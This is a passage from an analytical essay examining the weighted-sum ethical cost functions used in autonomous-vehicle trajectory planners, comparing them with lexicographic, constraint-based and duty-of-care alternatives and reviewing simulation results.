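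This effect is sharper at lower, more realistic risks. At γ = 40, J_M equals the average risk of 0.00007 from Geisslinger's simulation run when the greatest harm is about 0.79. When the greatest harm is 0.7, J_M is roughly a hundredth of that average risk, and at 0.9 it is about two hundred times as large. J_M would therefore have little influence on slow streets but would dominate wherever a very violent collision was possible, however unlikely.

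A smaller exponent would make the switch less abrupt, but J_M would dominate more often. Reporting only the three weights would omit the exponent, which is one of the planner's main moral settings.

### A limit on the weight of equality

J_E can favour levelling down. Whether J_B prevents this, as defenders of the sum might hope, depends on the weights, and the limit is easy to calculate.

Set J_M aside for a moment, and suppose that the car can lower the risk of the safest of n road users by a small amount ε, with no effect on anyone else. The average risk falls by ε/n. But the gaps between the safest person and each of the other n − 1 people all grow by ε. Since J_E divides the total by the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2, it rises by 2ε/n. The cost therefore changes by

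$$\frac{\varepsilon}{n}\,(2w_E-w_B)$$

If w_E is more than half of w_B, making the safest person safer raises the cost. The planner would then rank a trajectory that leaves that person in more danger as better, even though nobody else is safer. This threshold does not depend on the number of road users.

The survey's weights are within the limit because 0.117 is less than half of 0.535. The equal weights that Geisslinger and colleagues used in their 2023 simulation exceed it. With equal weights and without J_M, trajectory 2 has a lower cost than trajectory 1, even though the only difference is a higher risk for the occupant.

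Putting J_M back may not help, because J_M doesn't change if the safest person becomes safer only because a collision is less likely, with the harm it would cause unchanged. Few trajectories in real traffic differ only in the safest person's risk, so the simulated planner may seldom have levelled down, but its cost function still rewarded doing so.

With the plain sums of 2021, the limit on w_E is much stricter. Lowering the safest person's risk by ε reduces J_B by ε and raises J_E by (n − 1)ε, so w_E must not exceed w_B/(n − 1). With eleven road users, that is a tenth of w_B. The limit falls as the number of road users grows, so no fixed w_E above zero would meet it on every street. This is a better argument for averaging than keeping the terms in the same range.

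Within the limit, combining J_B and J_E is the same as averaging everyone's risk after giving more weight to people at greater risk. The safest person's risk gets a weight of w_B − 2w_E, the risk of the person in most danger gets w_B + 2w_E, and the weights for everyone else are evenly spaced between these. With the survey's figures, these two weights are 0.301 and 0.769, so the person in most danger counts about two and a half times as much as the safest. If the three principles are weighted equally, the two weights are −0.333 and 1, and the negative weight produces levelling down.

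So if w_E is small enough, a prioritarian can accept the equality term without believing that equality matters in itself. The term then gives moderate priority to people in more danger, but that priority depends on their position in the ranking, not on how large the differences are.

### Bystanders who change the choice

Averaging solves one problem and creates another. It lets people whom the decision doesn't affect change the outcome.

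Suppose that w_B and w_M are both 0.5, w_E is zero and γ is 1. Under option A, one person has a 90% chance of suffering a harm of 1, and a second person is safe. Under option B, both are certain to suffer a harm of 0.8. The average risk is 0.45 for A and 0.8 for B, and the greatest harm is 1 for A and 0.8 for B. The costs are

$$A:\;0.5\times0.45+0.5\times1=0.725\qquad B:\;0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.8=0.8$$

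and the planner chooses A. Now add four people on the pavement who are perfectly safe under either option. The averages fall to 0.15 and 0.267, but the greatest harms stay where they were:

$$A:\;0.5\times0.15+0.5\times1=0.575\qquad B:\;0.5\times0.267+0.5\times0.8\approx0.533$$

The planner now chooses B, which has almost twice the total risk, even though each option poses the same risks to the two people in danger as before. Two bystanders would have been enough to change the planner's choice.

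It is hard to think of a moral reason for this. The bystanders have nothing at stake, so their presence shouldn't affect the choice. It also makes the planner's ethical choices depend on its sensors. A car with a better camera might detect four more pedestrians in the distance, and that alone could make it choose differently from an older car in the same spot.

Geisslinger and colleagues averaged the other terms so that they wouldn't depend on the number of people. But J_M isn't an average, so each person's risk counts for less against it as more people come into view.

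The plain sum avoids this problem for J_B, since a person with no risk adds nothing to the total. In the example, J_B would be 0.95 for A and 1.2 for B regardless of the number of bystanders. The plain version of J_E still has the problem, because every safe bystander adds a gap for each person in danger. The sum of squared risks, discussed earlier, handles bystanders better than either version of the weighted sum, because they add nothing to it and it has no second term whose relative weight they could change.

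### Compromises that no weights can select

If a weighted sum gives a bad result, the natural response is to adjust the weights. Sometimes no adjustment will work.

Suppose a car is approaching a cyclist, and another vehicle is close behind the car. If the car holds its speed, a collision is unlikely but would be severe. If it brakes hard, the vehicle behind is more likely to hit it, but nobody would be badly hurt. Gentle braking falls in between. The figures are invented, with γ set to 1 and w_E to zero.

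| Manoeuvre | Average risk (J_B) | Greatest harm (J_M) |
|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0.010 | 0.90 |
| Brake gently | 0.021 | 0.61 |
| Brake hard | 0.030 | 0.30 |

Someone might reasonably choose gentle braking because the greatest harm is too high when holding speed and the average risk is too high with hard braking. But for gentle braking to have a lower cost than holding speed, w_B must be less than about 26 times w_M. For it to have a lower cost than hard braking, w_B must be more than about 34 times w_M. No weights meet both conditions. As w_B grows, the planner switches directly from hard braking to holding speed.

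The weighted sum never selects gentle braking because it is slightly worse on both terms than the midpoint between the two extremes, which has an average risk of 0.020 and a greatest harm of 0.60. For any weights, at least one of the extremes has a weighted cost no higher than the midpoint's, and therefore lower than gentle braking's. Yet no available manoeuvre is better than gentle braking on both terms. This makes it Pareto-optimal, meaning that improving it in one respect would make it worse in another.

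The problem is common in robotics. *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization* (Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora, 2023) gives a simple example in which a robot has to get past two obstacles by a route that should be short but not too close to either. Weighted sums found only a small part of the Pareto-optimal routes, and finer adjustment of the weights would not have found the rest. Weighted sums are guaranteed to find every Pareto-optimal trajectory only if the terms vary smoothly enough with the trajectory, without bumps or separate valleys. Obstacles break this condition, since passing on the left and passing on the right are separate good solutions with bad ones in between. When a planner picks from a list of 25 trajectories, the list can easily include Pareto-optimal ones that no choice of weights would select.

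Wilde and colleagues propose a weighted maximum, in which a trajectory's cost is its largest weighted term instead of the sum of its weighted terms. They add a very small multiple of the sum to break ties. With a weight of 30 for J_B and 1 for J_M, holding speed and braking hard each have a cost of 0.90, while gentle braking has a cost of 0.63 and ranks first. With the same weights, the weighted sum would be 1.20 for each extreme and 1.24 for gentle braking.

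With the right weights, the weighted maximum can select any Pareto-optimal trajectory. Its drawback is that a trajectory's cost depends almost entirely on its worst term, so large improvements in the other terms barely lower the cost. The extra computing would hardly matter for the Munich planner, which scores finished trajectories from a list, but the problem is much harder for planners that search for a route through a network.

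Being able to reach every compromise between terms is also not always an advantage, because some of those compromises are bad for people. Trajectory 2, for example, ranks between the other two on both J_B and J_E, but no weighted sum of those two terms can select it. It would need w_E to be more than half of w_B to beat trajectory 1, and less than a sixth of w_B to beat trajectory 3. That seems fortunate, since trajectory 2 is worse for the occupant than trajectory 1 and no safer for the cyclist. A weighted maximum with equal weights would choose trajectory 2, at a cost of 0.015 against 0.016 for each of the others.

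## The case against trading the principles off

With a weighted sum, a good enough score on one principle can make up for a bad score on another. Some critics think a planner shouldn't trade moral principles against each other like this, whatever the weights. In the main alternatives, the planner puts the principles in a fixed order, treats some of them as limits, or takes into account who caused the danger.

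### Kirchmair and Paulo's objection

*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) is a two-page comment on the Munich planner. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published both in 2023, the planner first. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo object that the planner takes some principles out of context, and that these principles may directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

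The complaint about context is fair for at least two of the three terms. Rawls meant maximin for choosing the basic principles of a society without knowing the probabilities. The Munich group drew on medical principles from Persad and colleagues, who thought treating people equally meant holding a lottery. A principle can still be right outside its original context, but the arguments for it may no longer apply.

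A planner needs weights because its principles sometimes conflict, so conflict alone is not a fault. The difficulty is that people who accept the theory behind one principle reject the reasons for the others. A utilitarian thinks the division of risk doesn't matter in itself, and would set w_E and w_M to zero. A strict follower of maximin thinks gains to other people can never justify leaving the worst-off person in more danger, and would set w_B to zero. Neither theory supports a compromise between these weightings, so defenders of the sum need a separate reason for it.

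Medical ethicists have had a similar argument for decades. In their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, Beauchamp and Childress ask doctors to balance several principles case by case. Gert, Culver and Clouser, who wrote *Bioethics: A Systematic Approach*, objected that a list of principles without a unifying theory cannot settle conflicts between them. Kirchmair and Paulo cite both books.

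The closest thing to a reply is the dissertation's account of how Geisslinger chose the principles. Geisslinger took ten from the literature and looked for those that fitted the legal guidelines and that an engineer could write as a formula. Geisslinger rejected egoism and altruism because they require the planner to distinguish its own vehicle from other road users, which conflicts with Rawls's veil of ignorance. Asking for everyone's consent was impossible because the planner makes ten decisions a second, although people could consent to the weights in advance.

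Geisslinger concedes that this method cannot guarantee a complete list. The dissertation also contrasts philosophers, who want internally consistent theories, with engineers, who want to improve on what exists. The engineers' approach is sensible for building a first version, but they can only tell whether a planner has improved if they know what it should achieve, and the theories disagree about that.

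### Putting the principles in order

A lexicographic ordering ranks trajectories by the first principle and uses the next one only to break ties. Wang and colleagues (2020) used this method in their *Ethical Decision-Making Platform in Autonomous Vehicles*. The thesis *Prioritized Obstacle Avoidance in Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* applies it to imminent crashes, where the planner ranks obstacles by the cost of hitting them and gives priority to avoiding those with the highest cost.

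Ranking the principles in strict order needs no weights, and no gain on a lower principle can make up for a loss on a higher one. That seems right for some pairs of aims. Few people would accept a slightly higher chance of killing a pedestrian to save parked cars from scratches, however many cars were involved.

Applying the principles in strict order works badly for J_B, J_M and J_E, because calculated risks almost never tie. In the example of the truck and the cyclist, the three trajectories have different values on every term, so the first principle decides everything. The six possible orders of the three principles produce only three rankings, each identical to the ranking under one term alone. If J_B comes first, a trajectory with an average risk of 0.01000 ranks above one with 0.01001, even if the second would cut the greatest harm from 0.9 to 0.1. The trolley variant with five lesser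 injuries does produce a tie in J_B, but only because it uses round numbers.

A common remedy is to allow some slack, as in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2015), which uses semi-autonomous driving as a test case. The planner keeps every option that comes close enough to the best on the first principle, then applies the second principle to those. Suppose J_B comes first and J_E second. With no slack, the planner chooses trajectory 1. With a slack of 0.0055 in average risk, it also keeps trajectory 2 and chooses it because it does better on equality. With a slack of 0.007, it also keeps trajectory 3, which does best on equality and is chosen instead.

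The slack is therefore a moral setting, much like a weight. It limits how much extra risk the planner may accept for the sake of equality, but it sets no minimum for the gain in equality, so the planner could use the whole allowance for a tiny improvement in J_E.

Slack can also make the choice depend on options that the planner rejects. With a slack of 0.0055, the planner chooses trajectory 2 when all three are available. If it had never generated trajectory 1, the lowest average risk would be 0.015, trajectory 3 would fall within the slack, and the planner would choose it. A planner that samples a few dozen trajectories could easily miss one that changes the result. A weighted sum doesn't have this problem, because each trajectory's cost depends only on that trajectory.

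In practice, a weighted sum can rank trajectories much as a lexicographic ordering does. *Optimization of Rulebooks via Asymptotically Representing Lexicographic Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) constructs a single function whose ranking approaches the lexicographic one. Large weights have the same effect on a short list of trajectories. With w_E at zero and γ at 1, the weighted sum ranks the three trajectories exactly as J_B does once w_B is more than 60 times w_M. But no fixed ratio would do this in every scene, because the difference in J_B between two trajectories can be arbitrarily small.

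### Rules as limits

Another approach turns some principles into limits that a trajectory must not exceed, and uses a cost function to choose among the remaining trajectories. In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), the engineers Gerdes and Thornton compared such limits to deontology, which judges actions by rules and duties, and cost functions to consequentialism, which judges them by their results. Thornton and colleagues developed the idea in *Incorporating Ethical Considerations into Automated Vehicle Control* (2017).

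The table shows what some limits would do in the example, alongside the orderings.

| Rule | Trajectories still available | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest J_B, with J_E to break ties | 1 | 1 |
| The same, with a slack of 0.0055 | 1, 2 | 2 |
| The same, with a slack of 0.007 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| No harm above 0.85, then lowest J_B | 2, 3 | 2 |
| No individual risk above 0.017, then lowest J_B | 3 | 3 |

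A planner that uses limits can choose compromises that it could not reach with a weighted sum. In the example of the car with another vehicle close behind, a weighted sum would not lead the planner to brake gently, whatever the weights. A planner that ruled out any harm above 0.7 and then minimised the average risk would brake gently, because holding speed exceeds the harm limit and hard braking has a higher average risk.

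A limit is also easier to state and debate than a weight. A regulator can check the rule "No cyclist may face a risk above this level", but hardly anyone can say what a w_M of 0.347 guarantees. However, a limit does nothing to discourage increases in risk below it. With the limit of 0.017, a planner may raise a cyclist's risk from 0.002 to 0.0169 but not from 0.0169 to 0.0171, even though the second increase is much smaller.

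The greater difficulty is that a planner with strict constraints has no answer when every trajectory breaks a limit, even though the car is still moving. Gerdes and Thornton suggest attaching high penalties to the constraints, with the highest for the most important ones. The car then obeys the rules whenever it can, and when it can't, the penalties determine which trajectory it takes. But this brings weights back in the same situations that make people worry about them. Halder, Christ and Althoff, in *Lexicographic Mixed-Integer Motion Planning with STL Constraints*, instead rank the rules in a rulebook and look for the trajectory that violates it least.

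### The ceiling on acceptable risk

The Munich planner already has a limit of this kind. One of the tests that sort its trajectories into levels is a maximum acceptable risk, R_max. If U is the set of trajectories and R(u) is the risk of trajectory u, the set that passes is

$$U_V=\begin{cases}\{u\in U : R(u)\le R_{max}\} & \text{if at least one trajectory qualifies}\\ U & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

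Geisslinger and colleagues illustrate this with a car behind some cyclists. Overtaking would exceed the ceiling, so the car stays behind, no matter how much time overtaking would save. For the car's own occupants, the planner combines the risks from separate collisions before applying the test. Risks of 0.01 and 0.02 from two other vehicles combine to 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or about 0.03.

The levels form a lexicographic ordering, but each level is so broad that many trajectories tie. Dozens can count as valid, and the cost function ranks them. The planner therefore never breaks the ceiling to save time when a valid trajectory exists, but below the ceiling it trades risk against time and comfort, and the three principles against each other.

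Geisslinger and colleagues don't fix a value for R_max. They suggest the safety of today's human drivers as a first indication, but expect the public to demand that automated cars be much safer. They also see the ceiling as a way to ask society how much risk it will accept in exchange for mobility. The ceiling applies to one plan at a time, though, so a cyclist's risk could stay just below it for several minutes while the planner made thousands of new plans.

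If no trajectory meets the ceiling, the planner drops the ceiling and chooses by the weighted risk terms alone. This sensibly puts safety first, but it also means that a trajectory far above the ceiling gets no extra penalty compared with one barely above it.

A stricter ceiling can therefore make someone less safe. In the example, a ceiling of 0.017 on each person's risk leaves only trajectory 3, where the cyclist's risk is 0.016. No trajectory meets a ceiling of 0.015, so the planner considers all three again. With the survey's weights and a harm exponent of 100, it chooses trajectory 1, and the cyclist's risk rises to 0.018. An easy fix would be to keep only the trajectories that exceed the ceiling by the least, which would select trajectory 3 again.

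### Discounting the risk of those who caused the danger

The full Munich cost function also has a responsibility term, J_R, which gives less weight to the risk to people who caused the danger. The reasons for it are fairness and deterrence. Pedestrians who know that automated cars always stop might step out in front of them on purpose, and a car that gave their safety full weight might endanger others to protect them.

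Each road user gets a number r, from 0 for no responsibility up to, but not including, 1. The term adds up everyone's risk multiplied by their r:

$$J_R(u)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i(u)\,R_i(u)$$

The planner subtracts this from the cost, after multiplying it by w_B/n. Combined with the total-risk term, it gives

$$w_B J_B(u)-\frac{w_B}{n}J_R(u)=\frac{w_B}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-r_i)\,R_i(u)$$

An r of 0.5 therefore halves the weight of a person's risk in the total. At 1, that person's risk would not count at all. Above 1, the weight would be negative, so putting the person in more danger would lower the planner's cost. Geisslinger keeps r below 1 to prevent this, since the aim is to settle trade-offs, not to punish anyone.

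Equation 7 in the preprint of the 2023 paper appears to contain a misprint. It ends in −w_B J_B, which would cancel the total-risk term and leave only equality and the greatest harm, but the surrounding text makes clear that the last term should be J_R. The dissertation divides J_R by the number of road users, n, but the preprint doesn't. Without that division, a responsible person's risk would get a negative weight whenever r was above 1/n, which is only 0.1 in a scene with ten people.

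Even the dissertation's version can produce negative weights, because J_E can lower a person's weight further. If the responsible person is also the safest in the scene, and J_M stays the same, the combined weight on their risk is proportional to w_B(1 − r) − 2w_E. With the survey's weights, this is negative when r exceeds about 0.56. The driver of a heavy truck who runs a red light might well be the safest person there, and the planner could then lower its cost by raising that driver's risk, even if nobody else benefited.

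The discount can change the choice in less extreme cases too. Suppose the cyclist's risk on trajectory 1 is 0.031 instead of 0.018. Total risk is then lowest on trajectory 2. But if the cyclist has broken a rule and r is above about 0.23, the discounted total is lowest on trajectory 1. Choosing trajectory 1 over trajectory 2 raises the cyclist's risk by 0.013 and lowers the occupant's by 0.010.

To decide who is responsible, the planner calculates each road user's reachable set, the area they could reach without breaking physical or traffic laws. If a collision happens outside the cyclist's reachable set, the cyclist counts as responsible for avoiding it. Drivers of motor vehicles always get a small r, because their vehicles bring most of the danger into traffic. A driver who runs into the vehicle in front is responsible because they had room to prevent it.

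The values of r remain undecided. Geisslinger thinks running a red light should count for more than failing to indicate, but gives no figures. The planner may also assign responsibility to the wrong person. If a driver swerves to avoid somebody outside the car's sensor range, the planner will treat the swerve as reckless. Geisslinger and colleagues admit that it cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for their life. They left J_R out of their simulations because the simulated road users didn't react to the car. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* also omits J_R and uses only the three-term sum.

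### The duty of care

Responsibility matters much more in the approach that J. Christian Gerdes of Stanford developed with engineers at Ford. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) treats driving as a social contract whose terms are in the traffic code and the court decisions that interpret it, so developers don't need a new moral theory. The paper proposes three rules, in order of priority: the car must maintain its duty of care to all road users, actively avoid harm, and follow the traffic code.

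Under this order, a car may cross a double yellow line to avoid a cyclist if nobody is coming the other way, because avoiding harm ranks above the traffic code and crossing breaches no duty to anyone else. American law allows similar exceptions. In a case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, an appeals judge remarked that nobody has to bleed to death in order to obey the Vehicle Code.

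The harder case is a cyclist who suddenly enters the car's lane when there is oncoming traffic. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Gerdes said the car should do everything it physically can to avoid the cyclist, but must not swerve into a driver who has done nothing wrong. Under this rule, the car resolves the conflict with the cyclist, who created it, without involving anyone else, and doesn't compare how many people each option might injure.

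Suppose five pedestrians step into the road illegally, and the car can save them only by killing one person on the pavement. On the duty-of-care view, the car brakes as hard as it can and stays on the road. A planner that minimises total risk kills the person on the pavement. With the responsibility discount, that planner would spare this person only if each pedestrian's r was above 0.8. In the Munich planner, the combined risk to enough people at fault can still outweigh the risk to one person who is not.

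One advantage of the duty-of-care view is that people who follow the rules know an automated car won't steer into them because of a calculation. The software's task is also simpler, because it doesn't have to predict in an instant how badly each possible crash would injure everyone. Gerdes considers such predictions practically impossible and thinks that a manufacturer whose car took one life to save five could face significant liability.

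But the view can be very harsh on people who make small mistakes. Suppose a child runs into the road and the car can either hit the child, with a harm of 0.9, or swerve and accept a 5% chance of a scrape with another car, with a harm of 0.1. The expected harm is 180 times greater if the car stays in its lane, yet a strict ban on putting anyone else at risk would forbid the swerve. D'Amato and colleagues also say that the car should avoid introducing "unreasonable risks", and a 5% chance of a scrape may be a reasonable one. The car could then save the child, but deciding that the risk was reasonable would still mean trading off the risk to the other driver against the child's life.

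Sometimes no road user is at fault for the conflict. Gerdes mentions that mechanical failures, falling trees and sinkholes can still cause collisions even if everyone keeps their duty of care. The truck driver and the cyclist are also both behaving properly. If the car keeps a reasonable distance from each, all three trajectories satisfy the duty of care, and the view doesn't rank them. To rank them, it would need a cost function or at least a precise safety margin, and setting that margin would mean deciding how much risk is acceptable.

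Geisslinger also worries that planners that rely on responsibility alone may put avoiding blame ahead of preventing accidents. The requirement to do everything possible for a person at fault partly addresses this, but it doesn't help when the only way to prevent the accident involves somebody else.

### German law and the case for braking

Germany passed an Act on Autonomous Driving in 2021, after its ethics commission had reported. The Act requires automated vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid harming one legal interest or another, it must consider their importance and give the highest priority to protecting human life. If it cannot avoid harm to one human life or another, it must not weigh those lives by personal characteristics.

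The second condition puts life before property, however valuable the property is. The Munich planner satisfies this part by leaving property damage out of its harm model. It is less clear whether the planner also puts life before lesser injuries, because H treats fatal injuries the same as other serious ones.

Beyond that, the conditions do little to settle the dispute between the three principles. They don't determine whether five lives count for more than one, or how to divide a small risk between a cyclist and a passenger. J_B, J_M and J_E all ignore personal characteristics, so all three appear compatible with the third condition. In *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Kirchmair (2023) refers to the Act's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas.

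In *Enter Technico*, a response to a book by Paulo and Kirchmair, Hölzer (2025) argues that a car facing an imminent crash should brake by default and not swerve. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz but wrote the article as a doctoral researcher in Hamburg. Hölzer's main reason for braking is that the outcome of swerving is uncertain. A car that swerves may encounter people it hasn't detected, and other drivers may react unpredictably. If it leaves the road, it may lose grip, roll over or hit an obstacle. Swerving to reduce harm is justified only if the car can predict the result well enough, and Hölzer thinks current systems often cannot.

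A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, R157, sets a similar rule. It permits an evasive manoeuvre only if the manoeuvre is at least as safe for the occupants and other road users as braking, doesn't cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path, and doesn't force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably. R157 covers systems that can hand control back to a human, while the German Act covers cars that need no driver. Hölzer argues that this difference hardly matters just before a crash, when no human could take over in time.

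A statistical argument also supports this caution. A planner that picks the lowest of many uncertain risk estimates will tend to pick one that is too low. If its estimates for swerving are less reliable than those for braking, it will swerve too often, even if the estimates are right on average. Braking by default corrects for this without anyone having to know the size of the error.

Hölzer defends the braking default only until cars can manage these uncertainties adequately, which leaves open what they should do afterwards. The default also applies only when a collision is imminent, so it doesn't settle where in its lane the car between the truck and the cyclist should drive.

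Braking is not always the safest response, either. In the example with a vehicle close behind, the greatest harm is lowest under hard braking, but the average risk is three times that of holding speed. The driver behind may be at fault for following too closely, but any passengers in that vehicle are not.

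## What simulations show about conflicts between the principles

The examples so far were chosen so that J_B, J_E and J_M conflict. In the case of the truck and the cyclist, each term selects a different trajectory. If the terms nearly always selected the same trajectory in real traffic, how to combine them would matter little in practice.

Geisslinger examined these conflicts in the dissertation using 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of simulated traffic situations for comparing planners. Each scenario gives the ego vehicle a starting position and a goal, such as reaching an area within a certain time. The other road users follow fixed tracks that researchers recorded in real traffic or designed by hand. The scenarios cover cities, country roads and motorways. Many of the hand-made ones are deliberately dangerous. At the 2023 CommonRoad competition, the winning planners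 solved only 36% of the scenarios in one phase and 50% in the other. Conflicts between the principles are therefore probably more common in this collection than on an ordinary drive.

### How often the principles disagree

Geisslinger worked out which trajectory each term would select on its own, and measured how far apart these trajectories would put the car after two seconds. The terms often selected similar trajectories. But in some scenarios the average distance was more than 10 metres for every pair of terms, and in a few it was more than 15. Ten metres is how far apart two cars would be after two seconds if they started side by side and one held its speed while the other braked fairly hard, at 5 m/s². J_M differed most from the other two terms.

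Complete planners would drive more alike than these distances suggest, because they also have terms for speed and lane position, which stay the same whichever moral term they use. Geisslinger found that the differences between planners were hardly noticeable to someone watching a single scenario.

The correlations between the terms show a similar pattern. When a linear formula predicts J_B from J_E and J_M, its predictions have a correlation of 0.431 with the actual values. The correlation is the same when J_E is predicted from the other two terms, so each formula accounts for about 19% of the variation (0.431 squared). For J_M, the correlation is only 0.063. J_M is more closely related to the planner's speed term, since speed is one of the main inputs to the harm model.

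J_B and J_E often rank trajectories the same way because, in most traffic, at most one person is in much danger. Suppose that only one of the n risks on the planner's list is noticeably above zero, and call it r. The average gap, 2r/n, is then twice the average risk, so the two terms produce identical rankings.

The principles can disagree when the car has to choose between different kinds of collision. Suppose the list contains four risks. On one trajectory, a cyclist faces a risk of r, and on another, the occupants of two cars each face r/2. The average risk is r/4 on both, but the average gap is r/2 on the first and r/3 on the second. J_E therefore selects the second trajectory, and would still do so if that trajectory's total risk were up to one and a half times that of the first.

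### What each principle did on its own

Geisslinger then ran the planner with one moral term at a time, alongside the usual terms for speed and lane position. The table shows the total harm from all simulated collisions in the 2,000 scenarios. It also includes results for a planner with all three moral terms and the survey's weights, a selfish planner that minimised only the ego vehicle's risk, and a baseline with no risk term. H is the chance of a serious injury in a collision, so a total of 15 means about 15 serious injuries. The figures for other vehicles are the dissertation's totals for all other road users minus the harm to vulnerable road users.

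| Planner | Ego vehicle | Other vehicles | Vulnerable road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J_B only | 9.32 | 4.00 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| J_E only | 14.74 | 4.61 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| J_M only | 16.26 | 6.55 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| All three, survey's weights | 9.48 | 4.23 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.16 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Baseline | 12.30 | 8.63 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

J_B produced the least total harm but not the lowest individual risks, because it allows a high risk to one person if the total risk is low.

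J_E was best for pedestrians and cyclists. Geisslinger correctly concludes that it shifts harm from vulnerable road users to people in motor vehicles, but compared with J_B, it reduced harm to vulnerable road users by only 0.69 and increased harm to everyone else by 6.03, almost nine times as much. Nearly all of the increase fell on the ego vehicle. Some of this harm may have come from hitting fixed obstacles or the edge of the road, which only the ego vehicle can do in these simulations. Still, one would expect this result from a cost term that can be lowered by making the safest person less safe.

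The most surprising result is that J_M, the term meant to give priority to the worst-off, left vulnerable road users with three times as much harm as J_B did, and with more than the selfish planner did. One likely reason is that J_M does little to keep the car away from a cyclist. The harm exponent may be another. It makes J_M tiny on most trajectories, so the terms for speed and lane position may have determined most of the choices, which would explain why the total is so close to the baseline's. The result is therefore strong evidence against using J_M alone in this form, but weak evidence against giving priority to the worst-off, because the comparison did not include minimising the greatest individual risk or the sum of squared risks.

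### The combined planner against a selfish one

For their 2023 paper, Geisslinger and colleagues had already compared a planner that gave the three principles equal weights with a selfish planner and a standard one that ignored risk. They also used 2,000 CommonRoad scenarios. Most of the estimated risks were close to zero under all three planners, so the researchers looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users.

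Among these, both planners that considered risk did better than the standard one for every group. The ego vehicle faced similar risks under the ethical and selfish planners, but other road users, especially vulnerable ones, faced much lower risks under the ethical planner. Geisslinger and colleagues describe this as shifting risk from vulnerable road users to the ego vehicle, which loses less than they gain. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced higher risks than the car's occupants, because a collision harms them more.

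A planner that minimises estimated risk should score well on estimated risk, so this partly tests whether the software works as intended. The hundred highest values may also come from a few encounters, because the planner updates its estimates ten times a second and one long encounter can produce many high values. Geisslinger later found the same pattern in the highest 1,000 and 10,000 values, which makes this less of a concern.

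The advantage was much smaller in the simulated collisions, which are a better test. Total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The harm figures aren't fully independent of the planner, because the same injury curve that guides its choices is also used to score the collisions. If the curve underestimates how badly a car injures a pedestrian, the planner will take too little care around pedestrians and the error won't show up in the results.

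When Geisslinger repeated the comparison with the survey's weights, the ethical planner did reduce the harm to other road users, from 6.57 to 5.73. The ego vehicle's average risk was about 50% higher than under the selfish planner, but the harm to it rose only from 8.97 to 9.48.

The table also shows that, compared with the selfish planner, the ethical one reduced harm to vulnerable road users by 1.91 but increased harm to the ego vehicle by 0.51 and to people in other vehicles by 1.07. About two-thirds of the added harm therefore fell on people who had not chosen to ride in the automated car. This could still be fair, since those people are better protected than cyclists, but it is harder to justify than increasing the danger to the automated car's own occupants.

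The total harm under the ethical and selfish planners differs by 0.33, which is less than one severe collision. If serious injuries occurred independently at these rates, it would take roughly two million scenarios to distinguish the two totals reliably, and about 11,000 to distinguish the planners' harm to vulnerable road users. These estimates are cautious because both planners drove through the same scenarios, which removes some of the randomness. Still, the simulations give fairly good reason to think the ethical planner protects pedestrians and cyclists better than the selfish one, but almost no reason to think it reduces total harm.

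They give even less reason to prefer the combination to J_B alone. Adding J_E and J_M at the survey's weights lowered the harm to vulnerable road users by 0.08 and raised the harm to everyone else by 0.39, but both differences are too small to mean much.

The ceiling on acceptable risk had a much larger effect on total harm. A ceiling of 10⁻⁵, or a one-in-100,000 chance of serious injury per plan, cut the ethical planner's total from 15.21 to 12.00. That is nearly ten times the difference between the ethical and selfish planners. Each group's share of the harm hardly changed. If the main goal is fewer injuries, adjusting the ceiling might therefore work better than adjusting the weights.

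### Training a driving program with the same terms

Li and Okhrin's driving program, trained by trial and error, is another test of the three terms. Their 2025 study has appeared under two titles, *Learning to Drive Ethically* and *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*. The program picks a target speed, a sideways position and the time in which to reach them, rather than scoring a list of trajectories. Separate software then computes a smooth trajectory and steers the car along it.

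They trained the program for 1.5 million time steps on 1,300 scenarios from real traffic recorded by the self-driving company Waymo, and tested it on 75 others. Dangerous moments are rare in the recordings, so the program replayed the most informative moments more often during training. It also had a memory of recent events, which helped it predict what other vehicles would do.

Li and Okhrin trained one version with the three-term ethical cost, another with a selfish cost that covered only the risk to the ego vehicle, and a standard version with neither. They tried three limits on each cost. Every version lost points for collisions, and more for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist than for hitting a vehicle, so even the selfish version had some incentive to protect vulnerable road users. The main text gives the weights of the three terms only as symbols.

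| Version | Cost limit | Risk to ego vehicle | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| Selfish | 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical | 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| Selfish | 0.75 | 0.044 | 0.157 |
| Ethical | 1.0 | 0.031 | 0.099 |
| Selfish | 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.119 |
| Standard | none | 0.082 | 0.398 |

The ethical version put other people at less risk than the selfish one at every limit. At the two stricter limits, it was also safer for its own occupants. Li and Okhrin conclude that considering other people's safety can also protect the car. This is plausible, since avoiding a collision helps both parties.

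Another possible explanation is that a limit of 0.6 is not equally strict for the ethical and selfish costs. The ethical cost includes the greatest harm on a trajectory, which is usually much larger than any risk, so the same limit may have forced the ethical version to drive more cautiously. A fairer comparison would adjust the limits until both versions made equally fast progress.

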